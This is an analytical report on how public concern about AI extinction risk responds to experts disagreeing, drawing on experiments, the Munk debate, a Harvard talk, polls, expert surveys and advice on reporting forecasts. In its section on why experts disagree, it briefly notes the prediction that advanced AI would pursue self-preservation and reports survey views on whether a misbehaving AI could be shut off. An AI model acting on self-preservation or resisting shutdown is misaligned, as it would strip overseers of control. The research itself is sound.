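No published experiment appears to have shown one group of people conflicting forecasts from AI experts and another group an equally wide range that the experts agree on. The evidence on AI comes from experiments that varied something else, from audiences at live events, and from opinion polls.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. With two equal groups, about 290 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect on preference as large as the 0.33 standard deviations Zhu and colleagues found for a medicine. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.16 standard deviations Shou and colleagues found for COVID-19 treatments would take about 1,200 participants, roughly the size of an ordinary opinion poll.

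Two studies come fairly close to testing how audiences respond to divergent AI forecasts. Field randomly gave the AI experts in his survey one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk, served as the baseline. Each expert read only one author, so none had to weigh conflicting views. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment on 635 Chinese adults that varied whether information about AI risk came from an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The experiment can show whom people believe, but not how they react when two of those sources disagree.

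### Timelines of 2026, 2030 and 2060

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how Americans react to different AI timelines. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. These forecasts differed only in the date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

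Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups. But earlier dates generally worried people no more than later ones, and none of the forecasts changed support for the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the only date that raised worry significantly by itself was 2060. (The same press release also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with that result and with the paper's abstract.)

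Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable that the upheaval would come in 2060 than in two years. If so, they gave less weight to an extreme forecast, as they might with Yampolskiy's 99%. However, the experiment didn't measure how credible people found the forecasts. The three dates may also have had similar effects, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups but not a much smaller one.

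Each participant saw a single date, so the experiment tests how readers respond to a forecast, not to disagreement between forecasters, but it still has implications for disagreement. If one expert says 2026 and another says 2060, a reader may believe either expert or settle on 2043. If none of these dates changes what she wants the government to do, which one she believes hardly matters for policy. Conflicting timelines could still affect her policy views by making the experts look incompetent, but probably not by changing which date she believes.

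This argument applies to jobs, and I would not extend it far. Extinction is a different kind of loss, and a reader who thinks it could come in 2030 might want emergency measures she would consider absurd if the date were 2060. Americans have also heard much more about AI since March 2024.

### Telling people that experts agree about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model, whose application to climate change Kahan criticised. People who read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI perceived more agreement among scientists. Those who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn were linked to greater support for AI research and greater willingness to raise awareness of it.

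The effect on support was indirect, which makes it weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of expert agreement by 10 percentage points, and people whose estimates are 10 points higher also score 0.3 points higher on support. The calculated indirect effect is then 0.3 points. But the researchers randomly assigned only the message, not people's estimates. If people who already like AI tend to assume experts like it too, the true effect could be zero.

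The experiments also tested messages about good news. A message that experts agree about a danger would have to influence people through worry instead of hope, and people may not respond to the two in the same way.

The researchers found that the message worked more through hope among people who thought scientists were good at working together, and more through beliefs among people who did not. Disagreement might therefore do harm in another way, because a public quarrel between AI experts could plausibly lower people's opinion of scientists' ability to cooperate as well as their estimate of how much scientists agree. If so, a later announcement that the experts had reached agreement would meet a less hopeful audience, though nobody has tested this.

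### A debate in Toronto and a book talk at Harvard

At a Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate.

Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that Tegmark put the existential risk from AI above 10%, Mitchell thought it negligible, and LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million.

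In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of the audience agreed before the debate that AI was an existential threat, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates recorded the three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the claim.

The second figure is not very reliable. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the audience voted later by email, and von Wendt notes that nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. If 40% of the motion's opponents had replied but only 35% of its supporters, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. An early report put the final figure at 61%. When the moderator asked for a show of hands, the people sitting behind the stage looked almost evenly split.

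When Munk Debates announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinion, it was reporting the net change in the vote, which can be much smaller than the share of people who switched sides. In an audience of 1,000, a net change of 3 percent could mean that 30 people turned against the motion, or that 200 turned against it and 170 turned in favor. In the second case, more than a third of the audience would have changed sides. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record changes in belief that leave a person's vote the same. Someone could arrive believing the risk was 30%, leave believing it was 5%, and vote both times that AI was an existential threat.

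The vote suggests that about two hours of open contradiction between eminent researchers did not cause a collapse in concern. It doesn't show whether the audience trusted the four researchers less afterwards, though the work of Smithson and of Zhu and colleagues would lead us to expect that.

Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the better arguments in the debate. A commenter on the post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but moved towards Bengio's position because LeCun and Mitchell had only said things he already knew and agreed with. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a viewer can favour one expert's arguments and learn more from another's.

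The Harvard event had better measurements and less disagreement. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

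*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies were largely unimpeded. The average answer, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

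| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data were 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if moves in both directions were equally common. But this calculation can't rule out the possibility that people gave the answer the speaker would like because they had just listened to him. The study also had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions twice with an unrelated talk in between. Both authors had been on the stage, and one of them had co-written the book.

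The audience was also unusual, in that their median answer before the talk was already around 50%, ten times the median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results from the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

Newcomers moved the most, but this pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. Kestin and Soares did not ask people how much they had already heard about the subject until the second survey. People whose views had just shifted a lot might well have concluded that they had known little before that evening, which would put the biggest movers in the top row. The result for experts depends on two people out of ten, whose answers could each have dropped by only one range.

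The Harvard audience's confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. In the experiments on advice and on sea level, by contrast, people who heard experts contradict each other became less sure of their answers. The Harvard audience heard objections, but no rival expert appeared alongside Soares to defend a forecast of 1%. If the rise in confidence was genuine, people may be able to hear counterarguments without the unease that comes from watching experts clash. Repeating the event with LeCun as a second speaker would be a fair test of this.

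### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hopkins (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hopkins reported 104 million views by the next day. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and posted his estimate of more than 10%.

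Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Shendruk and LeCun were among those who publicly disputed the warnings.

Polls offer a way to check whether the public became more afraid. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* includes a survey from late 2024, before the warnings, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News poll that also predates them. YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of registered voters from the early summer. Two polls came soon after the warnings. Landymore (2026) covers Politico's in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, and the other is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of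 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| When | What Americans said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
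| September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two thirds | Landymore |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

The last two figures are the highest, but the difference between 27% in June and 73% in September doesn't show that the warnings frightened the country, because the polls asked different questions. Someone who has believed since 2024 that the risk is 10% would probably tell Jain's pollsters that extinction isn't likely, tell Politico's that there is a moderate chance of it, and tell Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned.

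The earlier polls confirm how much the questions matter. The share who thought AI likely to destroy humanity was 53% in October 2025 and 27% the following summer, though the questions sound almost identical. It's hard to believe that half of the worried Americans stopped worrying in those eight months. The first poll sampled all adults and the second registered voters, and the answer options may also have differed. If such differences can put two polls 26 points apart, a rise of similar size after September can't be attributed to the news.

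Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because they asked the same question twice. In late September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The question isn't about extinction, and someone could become more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work. But the results give no sign of a general turn against AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August, before the warnings, that concern had already grown over several years.

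### Concern and disagreement at the same time

Regardless of what happened in September, most Americans said they were worried about AI's threat to human survival even while some of the most famous people in the field were publicly telling them not to be. This counts against the most extreme version of the credibility view, which holds that people dismiss the danger when they see experts disagree.

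The finding that 73% of Americans are worried doesn't count against the milder claim that disagreement makes people somewhat less concerned than they would have been. To test that claim, we would need to know how many Americans would be worried if the experts had agreed on a wide range. That figure might be 85% or 60%, and 73% is compatible with both.

We also don't know how much disagreement people had noticed. Someone who saw only Coxon's post heard one side. The report that LeCun had "zero concerns" came out after Politico published its poll, although he had been saying similar things for years. Much of that month's news was about agreement. Hubinger had backed Coxon, and Landymore reports that Amodei then called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, with the support of Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the experts were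 more united than before.

Resigning, unlike making a forecast, also required Coxon to give up his job, and people who suspect an expert of exaggerating may find him more believable after that. So even if the September news did raise concern, the resignation could be the reason, and Hubinger's number could have added very little.

The 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that discord among AI experts contributes to a conflicted public, and cites surveys about jobs, trust and governance. The surveys do show a divided public, but experts and the public may both be divided because the question is hard and the evidence is thin. In that case, the public would be just as split if the experts had not disagreed publicly.

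People who say they know more about AI, and who have therefore probably seen more of the experts' disagreement, are more worried about the technology. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. An earlier YouGov survey found a similar gap between people who used AI tools often (63%) and those who never did (37%). If seeing the disagreement made people dismiss the risk, we would expect these people to be less worried. But as with conflicting health news, the cause could run the other way, because worry may have led some people to read about AI.

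Political differences are slightly better evidence that people pick the expert they prefer. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. More recently, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals went from three points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more concerned, during years when both sides could always find an eminent scientist to cite. But conservatives' views hardly changed, and the polling doesn't show that experts changed liberals' minds. Liberals may have followed politicians or come to dislike the AI companies.

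Belief that AI is dangerous has had little effect on voters' political priorities so far. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their two most important issues. This looks like discounting in the sense of weaker policy views, but disagreement among experts may not be the cause. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who sees no way to prevent a disaster has little reason to list it. Menon and Zhang's participants were also unmoved on policy, although they had read about a forecast without any dissent.

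Support is much higher when pollsters ask about specific measures. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. People can evidently support a precaution without ranking the danger among their main concerns.

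### Trust in AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which national samples rated scientists on 13 qualities, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
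|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

Climate scientists largely agree about the main question in their field and AI scientists don't, but the table gives little evidence that this explains AI scientists' lower scores. The survey didn't ask about disagreement, and the score that stands out is the one for unintended consequences, which is a complaint about what AI does rather than what its experts say. AI scientists also trail climate scientists by much more on trustworthiness than on competence, which may have more to do with who employs them. In Politico's poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, and people can suspect this whether or not the leaders agree with each other.

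Liberals and conservatives rated AI scientists similarly in 2025, with liberals' ratings only 0.28 points higher. The gap for climate scientists in 2023 was 1.32 points. People with no political reason to trust one camp of AI experts over another may be easier to persuade about AI than about the climate. More recent YouGov figures suggest that this could be changing.

Low trust may also affect perceptions of AI risk differently from perceptions of the risks in most of the experiments. The bloggers in Zhu and colleagues' study did not make the medicine they described, and flood forecasters don't cause floods. People who stop trusting them have less reason to believe their claims but no new reason to be afraid. But many of the people who issue forecasts about AI also build it. Someone who decides that Anthropic's staff are careless or dishonest may take Hubinger's 10% estimate less seriously,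 yet become more afraid of what the company is making.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. If disagreement damages the credibility of experts at AI companies, the public may therefore be no less worried about AI. A loss of credibility would matter more for academics such as Bengio, who don't sell AI and whose warnings depend on people believing them.

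## How to report a survey of AI experts who disagree

Anyone who wants to know what AI experts currently think can start with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as a mix of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

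In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

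The survey implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, which experts gave a median probability of 80%, and half of that is 40%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, but a reader could mistake it for the range of opinion among experts.

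In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

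| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A journalist who left out the scenarios could report the risk this century as either 2% or 10% and cite the same survey.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recounts that in 2022 AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they said 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

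In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of 2027. Nine in ten experts put the chance below about 45%. By November 2026, AI had solved two of the problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). One event can't prove that 10% was a bad estimate, and some experts had answered low only because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. But it is a reason to put a survey's date next to its results, and not to imply that the truth must lie near the middle of the range of expert opinion.

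### Disagreement and each expert's own doubt

A set of forecasts can be uncertain because the experts disagree or because each of them is unsure. Surveys can measure both if they ask each expert for more than one number. For each quantity, Murphy and colleagues asked for a middle estimate, a low figure that the expert thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and a high figure that the expert thought had a 25% chance of being too low.

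| Forecast | Middle half of experts' middle estimates | A typical expert's own low and high figures | Share of variation from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9–30% | 9–28% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 10–40% | 8–35% | 47% |
| Sales of new US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 10–50% | 10–43% | 52% |

Across all questions of this kind, disagreement among experts accounted for 51% of the variation and experts' own doubt for 49%. A chart showing only the experts' middle estimates, or only one typical expert's range, would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty. Among members of the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variation.

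On AI timelines, too, researchers' own uncertainty is about as wide as the disagreement between them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a typical researcher's own 10–90% range was 45 years wide. The middle 70% of researchers put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away, a spread of 43 years.

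A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the calculation is different. Let pᵢ be the probability that expert i gives, and p̄ the average of all the experts' probabilities. Then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the event will happen, for someone who gives every expert equal weight. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which expert to believe, since an expert who says 30% still doesn't know what will happen. The second term measures how much the experts disagree.

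If half the experts say 1% and half say 30%, the average is 15.5% and the total uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.155 × 0.845, or 0.131. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for the average of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.110. The remaining 0.021 comes from their disagreement.

| Half the experts say | The other half say | Total | Experts' own uncertainty | Disagreement | Disagreement's share |
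|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.131 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 16% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 4% |
| 0% | 99% | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 98% |

The 0.021 is the same variance as the figure of about 210 for the matched pair of messages, in different units. It was the whole total for that pair because that calculation measured only the spread of the estimates, not whether the catastrophe would happen.

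The difference between experts who say 1% and 30% matters to a government, which would want to know which figure to plan for. Telling readers that these experts mostly agree would be a mistake, even though their disagreement supplies only 16% of the total uncertainty. The share is small because a single yes-or-no event is very uncertain even when everyone knows its probability. Even a tenfold disagreement, between 1% and 10%, supplies only 4%.

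The formula also can't distinguish an expert who is sure the probability is 15% from one who picked 15% for lack of a better guess. To find out how confident experts are in their estimates, researchers have to ask them for a range as well.

### Why the experts disagree

Members of the institute's panel explain their forecasts in writing, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert thought that nothing since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress since 2022 "qualitatively immense". One believed there was wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

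Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to frighten governments into imposing protections before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

Where experts work explains little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%.

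Experts' familiarity with safety research may matter more. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research.

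But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, and when Field gave experts warnings to read, their opinions barely changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a longer exchange, in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk over the next century worked through the question together. Neither side changed its view much, though the two sides were closer on the risk in the more distant future. A journalist therefore shouldn't imply that the disagreement is a misunderstanding a good conversation would clear up.

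### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2110 for occupations, even though the two questions sound almost equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. Adamczewski found that the earlier date received far more coverage.

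The researchers' forecasts also depended on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance of automating all tasks typically said 20 years ahead. Those asked for the probability in a given year typically gave 30% for 20 years ahead, and reached 50% only at 40 years. So a reader comparing two surveys may see a disagreement between experts that comes entirely from how the question was asked.

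Estimates of catastrophe also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers rephrased a question about extinction for members of the public in connection with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Definitions differ too, as they did in the list Axios compiled. The institute's panel forecasts the chance that a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, will die. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets a far lower threshold, which could be met by more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

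Even careful researchers can misreport their own survey question. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

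### Who counts as an expert

A survey's results depend partly on whom the organisers invite. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. At a 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The AI researchers who answered a similar question for AI Impacts in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

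Murphy and colleagues found that professional groups barely differ, but they did not treat safety researchers as a separate group. Field did, and found a large gap. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. Field had only about ten safety researchers, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

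Some invited experts may also refuse to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, so roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole.

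Murphy and colleagues weighted their results to match the groups from which they had recruited, and the typical forecast didn't change. Such weighting can correct for a shortage of economists among respondents, but not for a shortage of people who think the question is silly, because nobody knows how many of them there are.

### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that such questions treat researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety that are normal in science. In the summer of 2024 they asked 4,260 researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation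 (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

The finding that 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk corrects the false impression that they think mainly about extinction. It doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction unlikely. The question allowed only one worry, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and regards a flood of AI-written fraud as certain could reasonably name fraud. The team also counted concerns about aligning and controlling AI, which another 4% named, separately from existential risk. So "the median researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad" and "3% of researchers worry about it most" can both be true, although headlines based on them would seem to contradict each other.

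The AI Impacts researchers concede that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, but consider them one important part of the evidence. The critics nearly agree that the predictions are unreliable. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by the team that asked the open question, values experts' views as evidence of how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not as predictions.

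However, an official deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs at least a rough probability, which a list of worries doesn't provide. The better answer to the criticism is to ask both questions and publish the results together. Surveys can also ask what researchers want done. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers can agree on that even if one puts the risk at 2% and another at 30%.

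### One panel reported in five ways

In the example from the discussion of consensus messages, four of the ten experts put the risk at 1%, three at 5%, two at 20% and one at 30%. A journalist could describe these estimates in at least five ways.

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Single median | The median expert puts the risk at 5%. |
| Shared range | Experts put the risk at between 1% and 30%. |
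| Two named experts | Expert A puts the risk at 1%, but Expert B puts it at 30%. |
| Full distribution | Four experts say 1%, three say 5%, two say 20% and one says 30%. |
| Agreement, then reasons | All ten think faster progress would raise the risk. They disagree about whether early accidents would make governments act in time, and their estimates run from 1% to 30%. |

The four views of how audiences react make different predictions about these formats. The percentages are the estimates that readers would end up with.

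| Format | If disagreement costs credibility | If people move towards the worse forecast | If people combine the forecasts | If people keep their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single median | No loss | About 5% | About 5% | They have nothing to choose from |
| Shared range | Little loss | Above 15.5% if vagueness also alarms them | About 15.5% | They pick the end that suits them |
| Two named experts | Greatest loss | Furthest above 15.5% | About 15.5% | They side with one expert |
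| Full distribution | Some loss | Above 9% | About 9% | They side with one group |
| Agreement, then reasons | Some loss, if the reasons help | Above 15.5% | About 15.5% | They side with one explanation |

Readers who average the numbers they see could therefore arrive at 5%, 9% or 15.5%, even though the experts' forecasts are the same. Nobody has tested these five formats against each other on AI forecasts, so the evidence for each comes from other topics.

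The single median leaves out that three of the ten experts put the risk at least four times as high and four put it a fifth as high. Readers see no conflict, which should protect their trust for a while. But Batteux and colleagues found that people who had heard one exact figure for a vaccine lost more trust when a different figure followed. A median of 5% this year and 2% or 10% next year could have the same effect, even if only the question had changed.

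The shared range conveys how little anyone knows, but hides that seven of the ten experts put the risk at 5% or less. A reader who takes the midpoint as the estimate will think the risk is at least three times as high as those seven do. The range has the most experimental support as a way to protect trust, with evidence from the bloggers in Zhu and colleagues' study and the sea level forecasts in Benjamin and Budescu's. It does less to prevent polarisation, since participants in Dieckmann and colleagues' study interpreted ranges to suit their views.

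Naming two experts lets readers look up who they are and what they have to gain, but it leaves out the other eight. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts on the panel, ten agree exactly and only four match a 1% estimate with the 30% estimate. A journalist who picks the sharpest contrast therefore shows readers a disagreement that would appear less than one time in ten if the two experts were chosen at random. Most of the evidence that conflict lowers trust comes from messages in this format, so this format has the clearest risks of the five.

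A full distribution shows that only one expert answered 30%, while four answered 1%. The best evidence for using one is that people at the Paris climate conference found projections from 30 models no less credible when they saw every model than when they saw a single box summarising them. But the models, unlike experts, had no names or motives, and a chart takes more effort to read than a sentence.

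The chart also has to show each expert separately. Murphy and colleagues publish pooled curves that combine disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty, so a wide curve could come from a hundred unsure people or from two confident camps. Adamczewski prefers to shade the area that contains the middle half of experts' forecasts. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, however, he found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. Shading would fill most of the space between the clusters, where there are few researchers. A dot for each expert would show both clusters and the gap between them.

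Readers learn the most about the subject when a report starts with points of agreement and then explains the disagreement. But the writer chooses those points and, like the campaigner in the earlier example, can make the panel sound far more united than it is.

The evidence that explanations restore trust is also weak. When art experts disagreed, seeing each verdict only slightly reduced people's dislike of the conflict. In other experiments, giving possible reasons for a disagreement, such as different climate models or sample sizes, did not change people's reactions. The better argument for giving reasons is that readers can use them, whatever the effect on trust. A reader who knows that the experts disagree about how governments would respond to early accidents can watch what governments do after one.

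When there is room for only one sentence, a shortened distribution is probably the best choice: "Seven of the ten experts put the risk at 5% or less, but three put it at 20% or more." This gives readers both groups and their sizes without making them calculate anything. Nobody has tested this advice on AI.

### Whether a shared range is honest

To protect experts' credibility, a journalist might report that the panel of ten agrees on "between 1% and 30%", but this attributes to all ten a view that none of them expressed. The expert who said 1% may think that 30% is absurd. The experiments seem to support reporting a shared range, since people trust experts more when they agree on something vague, but both experts in those experiments gave the range themselves, as "between 30% and 70%" or "10 to 40 inches".

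"Experts' estimates run from 1% to 30%" accurately describes a spread of opinion, but it would be false to write "Experts agree that the risk is between 1% and 30%". The experiments support the second wording. Readers who understand the first wording will realise that the experts disagree, and may trust them less for it, while readers who don't understand it will get a false impression even though the sentence is true.

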